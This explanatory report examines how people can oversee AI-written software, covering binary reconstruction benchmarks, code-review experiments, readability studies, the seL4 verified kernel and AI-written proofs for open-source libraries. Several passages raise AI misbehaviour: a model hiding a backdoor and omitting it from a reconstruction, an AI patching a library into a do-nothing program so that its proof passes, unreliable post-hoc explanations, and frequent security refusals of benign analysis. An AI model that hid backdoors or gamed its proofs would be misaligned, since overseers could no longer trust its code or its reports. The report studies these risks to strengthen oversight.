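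Two obstacles that once protected binaries from analysis also now do little to stop the best model, GPT-6 Astra. Removing names at least halved the scores of the four weakest models but did not lower GPT-6 Astra's. The researchers also disguised some programs, using techniques similar to the ones companies use to stop people from studying their products. This cut Claude Fable 5.1's average score from 5.33 out of 6 to 0.32, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10.

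The argument that source code should be kept because AI can't read binaries is therefore already weak for programs of this size, and will probably soon be weak for larger ones. Size still matters, though. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real binaries in several groups and found that, depending on the group, between 2% and 39% had too much decompiled code to fit in a model's working memory of a million tokens. Models can work through such programs in pieces, but they then have to choose which parts to examine.

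SRE-Bench also differs from an audit in that its agents know there are six things to do. Someone checking a program for backdoors doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide when to stop looking.

### Whom to trust

Anyone who relies on an AI's account of a binary must also trust the model and the company that runs it. The company may also not allow the work. The public version of GPT-6 Astra gave gradable answers for only 181 of the 262 binaries, mainly because it often refused on security grounds. A model with downloadable weights avoids that problem, and Kimi K3, one such model, did as well as the closed models on the two small programs.

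It is safer to reconstruct a program's code with a model from a different developer than the model that wrote it, as with two AI-written compilers. A model that deliberately hid a backdoor would likely leave it out of the reconstruction.

A report that a program contains a backdoor is fairly easy to check, because the model can supply the input that is supposed to open it and anyone can try that input on an isolated computer. Requiring this demonstration would get rid of most invented findings. An auditor has no comparable test for a report that the program is clean.

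Repeating the analysis helps only if someone can tell which answer is right. In the unrestricted SRE-Bench runs, 126 of GPT-6 Astra's 1,048 attempts failed to complete all six tasks. The benchmark's private marking program identified the failures, but an auditor has no such program. Spence and colleagues say that choosing the correct answer without one is an open problem.

More people could check the AI's account if they had the source code. The backdoor that Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed took seven lines of C. A programmer reading them could have seen from the names that the command came from a network message. Checking this in the binary would have required following unnamed values from one instruction to the next, which few programmers can do.

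Source code helps models less as they improve. When Doria and colleagues gave nine models the original source code instead of the decompiler's output, average scores rose by 0.8 and 0.6 points out of 7, but the gain for the closed models was not statistically significant. Increasingly, the reason to keep source code is that people need it to check what the AI tells them and to learn why somebody made a particular choice.

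Keeping the readable code costs almost nothing. The 19 SRE-Bench programs have 321,401 lines in total, which would take up roughly 13 MB at 40 characters a line, less than a few phone photographs. Reconstructing code from a binary costs money every time somebody needs it, and the result then has to be checked.

Reconstruction is still valuable where outsiders have no access to the source code. Spence and colleagues cite a US government catalogue in which 46.5% of the vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited are in products from companies that don't release their source code. Reconstruction could also help where a company has the source code but can't reproduce the build. An AI could compare the binary with the source code, function by function, and list any behaviour in the binary that the source code doesn't account for. People could then examine those functions instead of relying on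 a general assurance that the program is safe.

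## Experiments on what people catch when they read code

Source code helps with oversight only if the people reading it notice what is wrong. In experiments, programmers often miss security flaws in readable code, though they find many more when asked to look for them. AI-written code scores about as well as human code for readability, but it tends to have different faults. Some companies produce so much of it that they no longer expect anyone to read every line.

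### How researchers measure readability

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers record signs of it. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026), in *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*, list the usual ones, and each has a weakness:

| Measure | What researchers record | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | How readable people say the code is, often from 1 to 5 | People overestimate how well they understand |
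| Correct answers | Answers to questions about what the code does | A few questions cover only part of the code |
| Time | How long people take to read the code | A fast reader may be skilled or careless |
| Eye tracking | Where people look and for how long | A long look can mean interest or confusion |
| Brain imaging and heart rate | Signs of mental effort | The equipment is expensive and suits only short pieces of code |

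Programmers can believe they understand code when they don't, and a reviewer who approves a change is making the same kind of claim to understand it. De Silva and colleagues reused data from an experiment in which 50 students and 13 professional developers read Java functions of 18 to 75 lines. Participants said whether they understood each function and then answered three questions about it. They said yes in 304 of 440 readings, but in 89 of those (about 29%) they answered at most one question correctly.

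A rule on readable code would be easier to enforce if a program could score readability. Many formulas count features of the text. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, is the number of decision points in a function plus one. The library's fine calculator has two decision points (whether the book is late and whether the fine exceeds the cap), so it scores 3, and the decompiler's version gets the same score even though its names are placeholders.

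Such formulas also take no account of the reader, although an experienced programmer may recognise at a glance a common pattern that a beginner has to work through line by line. Researchers have therefore trained machine-learning models on many features at once, including the reader's experience. De Silva and colleagues tried to improve six such models by adding the number of warnings from four verifiers, tools that try to prove that a program is free of certain errors, but this made no significant difference. An earlier analysis had found that people tend to struggle more with code that draws more warnings, but the correlation was only 0.23, so the warnings accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's results.

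A regulator therefore couldn't set a minimum readability score and rely on it to keep code understandable. Companies could also train their models to raise the score without making the code any clearer.

### Names

Compiling usually removes names, so experiments on names show part of what people lose without source code. In *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2018) asked 72 professional developers to find defects in short pieces of code. The names were whole words, abbreviations or single letters, and every developer worked with all three. The developers were 19% faster on average with whole words. Abbreviations were not significantly better than single letters.

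In a follow-up experiment, *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found defects about 14% faster when identifiers had longer, more descriptive names. They spent more time on the lines before the defect and jumped back and forth less. The advantage disappeared when they looked for a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, which people can spot without understanding the code.

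A programmer can safely use some single-letter names, such as `i` for a counter. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021) summarises research in which people strongly associated certain letters with certain meanings.

A saving of 14% to 19% is useful but modest. The participants also knew there was a defect to find, whereas reviewers usually don't know whether there is one.

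### Security flaws in plain sight

Larissa Braz and colleagues tested whether developers reviewing code notice a vulnerability they haven't been told about. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), developers in their first experiment often missed a common vulnerability that is easy to detect. Many of those who missed it found it once the researchers told them it was there.

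A milder hint also works. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment with 150 participants, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find the vulnerability. Giving them a security checklist as well did not significantly improve their results further, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in that change.

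If the eightfold increase refers to probability, at most one in eight reviewers can have found the flaw without being asked. Figures from such experiments often refer to odds instead, and an eightfold increase in odds could mean, for example, that asking raised detection from one in three reviewers to four in five. Either way, many reviewers knew enough to find the flaw but weren't looking for it.

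One likely reason is that people review code for many purposes. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14% of 570 review comments were about defects. The rest concerned matters such as teaching, better approaches and team norms.

A rule that only required human review would therefore achieve less than one that also told reviewers what to look for. Adding that instruction takes almost no effort, although it might lose its effect if it came with every change. The results may also overstate how well reviewers would catch deliberate attacks, because someone who hides a backdoor, as Jia Tan did in xz, can choose a form that reviewers don't expect.

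### How AI-written code differs

*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared Python functions that people had written before 2022 with functions that five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, wrote for the same tasks. Of the 2,735 tasks, 1,000 came from open-source projects and 1,735 from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. The researchers scored the readability of every function with a formula that covers wording, layout and complexity. The AI version scored higher in 57% of the comparisons from open-source projects and 51% of those from LeetCode. The overall difference was statistically significant but small, with an effect size of 0.104, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum.

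The faults differed more than the scores. Ye and colleagues took a sample of 1,000 pairs and labelled the faults in whichever function had scored lower. As shares of all the faults they labelled from a standard list, their counts come to:

| Fault | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Missing comments | 27% | 7% |
| Inconsistent style | 26% | 10% |
| Unnecessary complexity | 19% | 33% |
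| Poor structure | 11% | 11% |
| Poor names | 10% | 15% |
| Unexplained values | 3% | 6% |
| Duplicated code | 3% | 1% |
| Redundant comments | 1% | 17% |

The models tended to add too much, whereas people more often left things out. Some AI functions also used unfamiliar libraries without explanation or several variables for the same purpose. Since Ye and colleagues chose the most readable AI version for each task, typical AI code probably has more faults than their sample.

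The faults are better evidence than the overall scores, because the scoring formula agreed with human judgements on only about three quarters of the 360 pieces of code used to test it. De Silva and colleagues also cite a study in which older formulas poorly matched people's opinions of AI-written code. And functions of 5 to 100 lines can't show whether a large program is understandable as a whole.

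*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is a much larger comparison, of 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. The researchers took functions from open-source projects and had models write new versions from the programmers' short descriptions. The AI versions had about half as many lines and half the cyclomatic complexity.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that AI-written code is often too complex, because Ye and colleagues labelled faults only in functions that had scored worse than their counterparts, whereas Improta and colleagues compared all of theirs. The human functions also came from projects maintained over time, so they had probably gained checks for unusual cases that the descriptions didn't mention.

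Shorter code is quicker to read, but a reviewer can easily overlook a missing check. If an AI left the line that handles early returns out of the fine calculator, the function would look just as tidy.

Automatic checkers found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI-written Python and Java than in the human versions. In C, the human-written code had more severe memory errors. The models in this comparison are fairly old, but Improta and colleagues also gave 600 tasks to the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The checkers reported defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary work because the researchers chose tasks that tend to cause problems. Automatic checkers also raise false alarms.

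### Polished code and missing reasons

Reviewers who learned on human code may take untidiness as a sign of carelessness, but AI-written code seldom looks untidy. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied what programmers say about this. They collected 38,709 blog articles and forum threads, used an AI model to label a sample of 3,100, and worked out by hand how the factors people mentioned affect one another.

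Many programmers said they approve code faster when it looks professional. One wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Others had learned to distrust AI-written code, so they read it more slowly and said they caught more.

Programmers also complained that nobody could tell them why the code was written as it was. A reviewer can ask a colleague about an odd choice, but with AI-written code they often have to work out the reason themselves before they can judge whether the code achieves its purpose. Shavit answered that the AI would always be available to explain. But a reviewer can't easily tell whether the explanation reflects how the model arrived at the code or is a plausible account produced afterwards.

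Explanations from human authors do seem to help. In 2006 the maker of a code review tool studied 2,500 reviews at the network company Cisco and published the results on CMCrossroads, a site about software development. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes for the reviewers, who then found hardly any defects. The toolmaker read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had mostly found their own mistakes while writing the notes. A model might catch errors this way too, but its notes could also make flawed code look more convincing.

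The opinions that Agarwal and colleagues gathered are weaker evidence than an experiment. Some come from companies that sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the source documents. The researchers present their theory as claims for others to test.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined records of actual reviews, for changes that AI agents had proposed to public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted changes had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes by people. But for 40.1% of the AI changes, the only person who looked at the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with a corresponding figure of 21.5% for human changes. Whether oversight looks weaker or stronger for AI-written code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

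*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, most of the conditions that reviewers set for spending time on an AI-written change concerned the person submitting it. Reviewers wanted that person to have limited the change's scope, explained its purpose and tested it, and to remain responsible for it.

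Research on how professionals judge AI-written code is at an early stage. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to interview 20 to 50 software professionals but reports no results yet.

### How long the reading would take

The amount of code is a separate problem. In *The Big Bang* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, Joni Klippert of the security company StackHawk says a financial services firm went from producing 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000 after adopting the AI coding tool Cursor, and built up a backlog of a million lines awaiting review.

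The Cisco study gives a rough speed limit for careful reading. Its author advised against going faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, because faster reviewers found fewer defects per line. People who went faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably weren't looking at the code at all. At 400 lines an hour, the firm's reading load is:

| Code to read | Lines | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A month's output before Cursor | 25,000 | 62.5 |
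| A month's output with Cursor | 250,000 | 625 |
| The backlog | 1,000,000 | 2,500 |

A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so reading the new code would take about four full-time reviewers. Reading the backlog would take one person almost 16 months. In practice the firm would need more people, because the Cisco study also found that reviewers should stop after 60 to 90 minutes. If reviewers could read carefully for four hours a day, the firm would need eight of them.

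These figures are rough. The speed limit is twenty years old and comes from a company that sells a review tool, and AI-written code may take more or less time per line to review. A financial firm could still afford eight reviewers, but finding them may be harder. Joe Sullivan, who advises a venture capital firm, told the newspaper that there aren't enough application security engineers in the world to meet the needs of American companies alone.

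Keeping reviewers attentive would also be difficult. Programmers quoted by Agarwal and colleagues say that reviewing AI-written code is more tiring than writing their own, and that exhausted reviewers start approving changes without really reading them. Some also worry that people who only review will lose the programming skill they need to review well.

The reading load varies widely between developers. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that the median Cursor user generates about 700 lines a week, which a colleague could read in 1.75 hours. A user at the 90th percentile generates close to 9,000, which would take 22.5 hours, more than half of a colleague's working week. Careful reading is therefore still practical for the typical user's code, but not for the heaviest users'.

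Dividing the work into small changes would help. Duerschmid, in *Modern Code Review*, summarises research from 2025 in which reviewers read from beginning to end mainly when a change had fewer than 175 lines. With larger changes, they chose what to read first by how difficult it looked. To keep every change under 175 lines, the financial firm would have to submit more than 1,400 changes a month, or nearly 70 every working day.

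### Where people have stopped reading every line

Some AI developers no longer try to read all their code. Anthropic acknowledged in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) that reviewers were skimming many changes. Osmani, who helps build the company's coding tool, Claude Code, writes that by the second quarter of 2026 a typical Anthropic engineer was merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that people do not read every line carefully.

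Anthropic now has its models review nearly every change, often several times before a person sees it. A person still has to approve the change but decides how closely to read it. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* advises reviewers to focus on whether the change fulfills the plan's intent and whether the risk is acceptable. In an October post that Willison quotes, Osmani and two colleagues write that asking whether a human read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

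According to Osmani, the share of changes that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after automated review began, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. Anthropic also examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that automated review would have caught about a third of them. The existing checks had missed all of these bugs. The figures come from a company that sells the tool.

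Reviewers can also run the changed program instead of reading it. Willison describes a service by Farid Zakaria that lets reviewers try a proposed version of a program in a web browser. This works well for checking visible behaviour, but a reviewer would be unlikely to trigger a backdoor by chance.

Some companies and projects still require human review. Sachin Kamdar, a co-founder of the AI company Elvex, requires a person to review all of its code, because otherwise nobody would know why something broke. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 popular GitHub projects, 118 of which had a policy on AI contributions. About three quarters of those policies required human involvement. The whiteboard company Tldraw went further and stopped accepting outside contributions in January, after receiving a large number of changes that its founder thought came from bots.

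Requiring human approval doesn't ensure that anyone reads the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* relays anecdotes about developers who approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments. A company where developers do this could truthfully tell a regulator that a person had approved every change.

Osmani expects each industry to stop reading most of its code at a pace that depends on how hard it is to check code nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. By that standard, a company can reasonably skip reading the code for a web page that it can restore in minutes, but not the code for a pacemaker.

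### What unread code is good for

Defenders of requiring all code to be readable can argue that the requirement is useful even if people read only a small part of it, because they need readable code for spot checks, for investigations and for checking what an AI reviewer reports.

Spot checks work against mistakes that recur. Suppose reviewers read a random 5% of changes and notice half of the faults in them. If a model makes the same mistake in 50 changes, the chance that they notice it is 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or about 72%. But they have only a 2.5% chance of noticing a backdoor that appears in a single change. They can improve those odds by concentrating on sensitive code, such as logins and payments, provided that they know which code is sensitive, and few people would have included xz, a compression library, before a backdoor was found in it.

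The case for keeping readable code for investigations is stronger. An investigator already knows that something is wrong, and in the first experiment by Braz and colleagues, many reviewers who had missed a flaw found it once they knew it was there. Freund likewise traced the xz backdoor through public files that he had no reason to read until his logins slowed down. This works even if nobody has read the code in advance, as long as someone has kept it and can show that it matches the binary. But the damage may already have happened by then.

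AI-assisted review could bring some of the same benefit before release. When an AI reviewer flags a line and describes the problem, a person knows where to look and what to look for, like the reviewers who were asked to focus on security. If the source code is readable, they can often confirm or reject the warning quickly, which matters because wrong warnings can mislead people, as they did in the decompilation experiment.

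AI reviewers need readable code less as they improve, although Ye and colleagues cite 2024 research in which models struggled with hard-to-read code.

A rule could therefore require companies to keep readable code for all their software, since storing it costs little, but require people to read it carefully only where a failure would be hard to undo. In those cases, the rule could also limit the size of each change and name the kinds of flaws reviewers must look for.

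## The seL4 kernel: proof from specification to binary

If people can't read all the code that AI produces, they could read a specification instead and ask for a proof that the code meets it. The best-known test of this idea is seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers in Sydney proved correct in 2009. On some processors the proof now extends from security properties down to the machine code, so people no longer have to trust the compiler and, in principle, wouldn't have to read the source code either.

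### Proving the fine calculator correct

The library's fine calculator is small enough to prove by hand. Tony Hoare introduced a common notation for this in 1969. It puts a condition that holds before the program runs on the left, the program in the middle, and a condition that must hold afterwards on the right:

{ d ≤ 107,374,182 } fee = late_fee(d) { fee = 0 if d ≤ 0, otherwise fee = min(20d, 500) }

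The proof splits the possible inputs into three groups:

1. If d ≤ 0, the function returns 0, as required.
2. If d is between 1 and 25, then 20d is at most 500. The function returns 20d, which is the correct minimum.
3. If d is between 26 and 107,374,182, then 20d is more than 500 but no more than 2,147,483,640, which still fits in a 32-bit `int`. The function returns 500.

These few lines cover more than two billion inputs. The same kind of argument works for functions with two 64-bit inputs, which nobody could test exhaustively.

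Without the condition on the left, the proof would fail because the multiplication overflows for larger values of d. Failed proofs often expose bugs like this. The programmer could keep the condition and make sure the rest of the program satisfies it, or change the function to return 500 for anything over 25 days before it multiplies, and then prove the result for every possible `int`.

For real programs, people and automatic tools look for the steps of a proof, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. The seL4 researchers used a checker called Isabelle/HOL. Only its small core can accept a step as proved, so a bug elsewhere can't make Isabelle/HOL accept a false theorem.

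The proof doesn't show that twenty cents is the correct rate. It would still succeed if somebody had typed 200 in both the specification and the code. It also covers only what the specification mentions. The condition on the right is only about the fee, so a version that returned the correct fee and also deleted the library's catalogue would satisfy it. To rule that out, the specification would have to say that the function changes nothing else.

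### From security properties to machine code

A kernel runs with full control of the processor, so a single bug in it can damage anything on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only the most basic jobs, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language in the 2009 version. Linux's kernel has tens of millions of lines. The original proof covered 7,500 of seL4's lines of C.

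Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe the kernel at five levels of detail:

| Layer | What it describes | Link to the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Security properties | Programs can't change or learn anything without permission | |
| Abstract specification | What the kernel does in response to every request, but not how | The researchers proved that it enforces the security properties |
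| Executable specification | The data structures and algorithms | They proved that it follows the abstract specification |
| C code | The working program | They proved that it follows the executable specification |
| Binary | The processor's instructions | Automatic tools proved that it follows the C code |

Each link in the proof chain below the security properties is a refinement. A program P refines a specification S if S allows everything P can do, that is, if behaviours(P) ⊆ behaviours(S). Refinement is transitive, so if the binary refines the C code and the C code refines the specification, the binary also refines the specification.

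To prove a refinement, the researchers defined a relation R that pairs each detailed state of the kernel with an abstract one. They then had to show that if R pairs an abstract state σ with a detailed state s, and the code can move from s to s′, the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′. For example, the abstract specification can state just a condition that the next program to run must meet, while the code searches lists of waiting programs sorted by priority. The proof works only if those lists are always accurate, so the researchers had to show that no kernel operation corrupts them. Proving invariants, the facts that every operation preserves, took 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification.

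The proof makes no assumptions about how other programs behave, so it holds even if they are malicious. It also rules out backdoors in the verified code. The abstract specification describes everything the kernel may do in response to a request, so a backdoor would violate the specification and the proof would fail.

Some properties don't carry over from a specification to its refinements. Suppose a specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready. Code that ran one program when a secret bit was 0 and another when it was 1 would obey the specification, but anyone who saw which program ran would learn the bit. Klein and colleagues therefore had to rewrite the abstract specification to remove such choices before they could prove confidentiality. The rewrite took 18.5 person-months, almost as long as the 20.4 they spent on the proof itself.

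### Twenty person-years

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those went into tools that other projects could reuse, so Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take six person-years. The security proofs added 4.1 person-years, and the binary proof added two.

In 2009 the proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every verified line of C. Trustworthy Systems estimated that it would make a stack of paper half a metre high. By 2022 the proof had grown to more than a million lines, as the kernel gained features and the researchers proved more about it (Andronick, *The seL4 Verification Journey*, 2022).

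Student projects and an effort to adapt the kernel to PC processors had already turned up 16 defects in the C code. The proof turned up another 144, mostly typing errors, misreadings of the specification and missed updates. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009. The foundation exists to promote seL4, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so outsiders can check the claim.

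Changes to the kernel can require a lot of proof work. Klein and colleagues added a request that combined several existing ones, which took a day to write and about a week to prove. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took a person-year. Different processors and configurations also need their own proofs. Proofcraft (2026), the company that does much of this work, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026.

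At these prices, hardly any of the code AI now writes would be formally verified. The price may soon fall, since Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

### Two ways to stop trusting the compiler

The 2009 proof ended at the C code and assumed that GCC translated it correctly, but ordinary compilers do make mistakes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested them with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs for which the language standard allows only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the binaries and compared their results. If one binary gave a different result from the rest, its compiler had probably made a wrong-code error, meaning that it had silently compiled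 the program incorrectly.

Sewell, Myreen and Klein report in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* that the Csmith tests found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 compilers. These included crashes and wrong-code errors. One of the compilers was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues had developed together with a proof of its correctness. Its five defects were all in the front end, which reads the source text and which the proof didn't cover at the time. The testers used about six years of processor time on CompCert, and by early 2011 it was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

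CompCert's developers proved a statement about every program that it can compile. For any source code s that follows the C standard:

if CompCert(s) = b, then behaviours(b) ⊆ behaviours(s)

They produce slower binaries because every optimisation needs a proof. Leroy reported in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) that programs compiled with CompCert ran about 7% slower than those compiled with GCC at its first level of optimisation, and 12% slower than at its second. The difference hardly matters for most safety-critical devices, but a company with thousands of servers would notice it.

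CompCert has to be compiled by an ordinary compiler, so Thompson's attack could still compromise it. CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of the language ML, avoids this problem because its developers ran it on its own source code inside a proof checker. Their proof therefore covers the compiler's binary as well as its source code.

The other approach, translation validation, checks the compiler's output every time instead of proving the compiler correct. A tool tries to prove that behaviours(b) ⊆ behaviours(s) for one particular s and b. *Translation Validation for seL4* (2013) traces the idea to a 1998 paper by Amir Pnueli and colleagues, who wanted to avoid updating a compiler's proof whenever the compiler changed.

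The seL4 researchers tried CompCert first. It compiled the kernel after minor changes, but the result crashed because the instructions for joining the pieces of machine code relied on behavior specific to GCC. That was easy to fix. A harder problem was that seL4, like other kernels, deliberately breaks some rules of the C standard, and CompCert's theorem doesn't apply to code that does. The researchers also couldn't be sure that CompCert's proof and their own used the same interpretation of C.

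They therefore kept GCC and checked its binary. A decompiler turns each function's machine code into a logical formula, using a detailed model of the Arm processor. It has to prove that each formula matches the instructions, which a language model doesn't have to do. Other tools convert the function's C code into the same form, and automatic solvers then try to prove that the machine code refines the C code. Because the solvers check GCC's output, the proof would fail if GCC made a harmful change to a verified function, whether through a bug or Thompson's backdoor. Unlike double-compiling, this method doesn't require a second compiler.

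The method worked for every function in the original proof when GCC used its first level of optimisation. At the second level, which seL4 normally uses, it worked for 214 of 266 functions. Matching the two versions of a program gets harder as the compiler rearranges it more. Using the first level slowed the kernel by 15% to 20%, so checking each compilation reduced speed at least as much as using CompCert does, although the measurements come from different programs.

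### What people still have to trust

A theorem about seL4 holds only if its assumptions do. seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, and the main ones are:

- About 340 lines of assembly language, which mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up.
- The hardware, which must work as the formal model says. Researchers have tested the model of Arm's instructions extensively against real chips.
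- Devices that can write directly to memory, which could overwrite the kernel if they misbehave.
- The proof tools. A separate, smaller program can recheck Isabelle's proofs, but the solvers that compare the binary with the C code are larger and offer less assurance.

People must also trust that the specification describes what they want. The foundation considers errors in the proof tools much less likely than a false assumption about the code or the hardware.

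The kernel's record supports that view. The foundation has found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, and seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes two serious ones. One, present in all earlier versions for 32-bit Arm processors, let a program with enough permissions crash the whole system. The other let one program overwrite another's value. Both affected verified configurations because they were in cache management and the code that switches between programs, which the proofs assume to be correct. Developers audited more of the unverified code for the next version, and seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the problems.

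Other verified systems show the same pattern. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the operating system, network and disk | 11 |
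| Specifications | 3 |
| Tools that run the proofs | 2 |

Some of these bugs could crash a server or return wrong results. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. The proofs had worked, but a crash does a customer the same harm whether the bug is in verified or unverified code. Reviewers of verified software should spend their time on the code where the two meet.

### Reading the specification instead of the code

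The seL4 kernel would have the same proved properties if somebody replaced every name in its C code with a placeholder and deleted the comments, or if an AI had written the code in a style that nobody could follow. This is the strongest case for dropping readable source code, because people could read the specification and run the proof checker themselves instead of taking the AI's word for what a program does.

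People would still have a lot to read, since the abstract specification had about 4,900 lines in 2009, more than half as many as the C code. Far fewer people can read Isabelle's notation than can read C. The security properties are much shorter, but someone who read only those would learn very little about what the kernel does for programs beyond preventing them from interfering with each other.

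Specifications also contain mistakes. While proving that the executable specification followed the abstract one, Klein and colleagues made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. The proof exposed the bugs because the researchers had developed the two specifications partly independently, so a mistake in one usually conflicted with the other. If a single AI model wrote both the specification and the code, it could put the same misunderstanding into both, and the proof would succeed. The seL4 developers still run tests on verified code, partly to check that the specification matches what they intended.

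Some important properties are missing from the specification. The confidentiality proof covers information that passes through the kernel's memory, but not through timing. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains how a malicious program can exploit this. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, which programs share. The data one program loads can change how long another takes to read its own data, so the first can pass the second a secret one bit at a time by choosing what to load. The confidentiality theorem remains true because its model of the hardware does not include this channel.

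Reading the C code would not reveal much about this leak either, since it comes from the processor. To prevent the leak, the kernel must divide each cache between programs or clear it before switching from one to another, and make every switch take the same time. The PC and Arm processors that researchers tested lacked some of the necessary instructions. Sison's group in Sydney now has them on a research processor, developed with ETH Zürich, and is working on a proof that seL4 prevents these leaks on that processor.

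Code can also leak information through how long it takes to run, and readable source helps people catch this. Suppose an AI wrote a program that always calculated borrowers' fines correctly but took slightly longer for certain borrowers. The proof would succeed because the program would meet its specification. A programmer reading clear source code would wonder why a function that does one multiplication contains a loop that does nothing, but probably nobody would notice the loop if the code were unreadable.

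Most developers learn how seL4 behaves from its reference manual, which is in English. Sison points out that nobody has yet proved that the abstract specification does everything the manual leads them to expect. For example, the manual describes a request that makes a program wait until another program sends it a signal. Proving that this works as described requires accounting for everything else the kernel might do during the wait, and Sison knows of no earlier project that has done so for any kernel. The group's proofs for the first few cases are almost complete.

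A kernel also suits this approach unusually well because its job is precise. Nobody has a complete formal specification of a fair benefits decision or a useful search result. People can still prove narrower properties of software that produces these, such as that it never reads outside its own memory. But a program can have such a property and still contain a backdoor, so the proof can't replace reading the code.

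A rule could therefore allow unreadable source code only where a complete specification exists and a proof connects it to the binary. It would still have to require readable code for any part the proof assumes is correct. In seL4 that is about 1,540 lines of assembly language and start-up code, which a reviewer could read in about four hours at the pace recommended in the Cisco study. The exemption would save little work, because the 8,700 lines of C in the 2009 kernel would take about 22 hours to read at the same pace, compared with 20 person-years for the proof.

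The exemption would be more useful where unreadable code runs faster, as with the graphics chip program that OpenAI's engineers couldn't explain. seL4 contains a small example. Programs send each other messages constantly, so the developers wrote a second, heavily optimised version of the code for the most common kinds of message. Klein and colleagues proved that it behaves exactly like the ordinary version. The proof took one engineer about five months of work and uncovered a few rare defects. The verified version is almost as fast as the one with the defects. An AI could write the fast version in any style, as long as it also supplied a readable version and a proof that the two always do the same thing.

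## AI-written proofs for 123 software libraries

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced a project in which Claude wrote proofs about security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proof checker Rocq confirmed every step, so people need to read only the theorems, not the proofs. Critics soon pointed out that some of the theorems cover little.

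### From a test to a theorem

The project avoided most of the work of writing specifications by choosing libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software with fuzzers. Each library already has a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the library. Claude had to prove that no input could cause a crash, while a fuzzer can show only that the inputs it tried didn't cause one.

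Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, a critique from the National University of Singapore, describe the procedure:

1. Compile the library and its harness into a single binary for RISC-V, a family of processors. For C and C++ code, the compiler adds checks that turn silent memory errors into crashes.
2. Combine the binary with formal models of the processor and of Linux to generate the theorem, which is that the program never crashes. No person writes any part of it by hand.
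3. Have Claude write a proof for Rocq to check.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, have it patch the library, then generate a new theorem for the patched binary.

Claude did this for 239 harnesses, since some libraries have several. The fourth step makes cheating possible, because a program that does nothing never crashes. To discourage this, the project penalised patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every patch.

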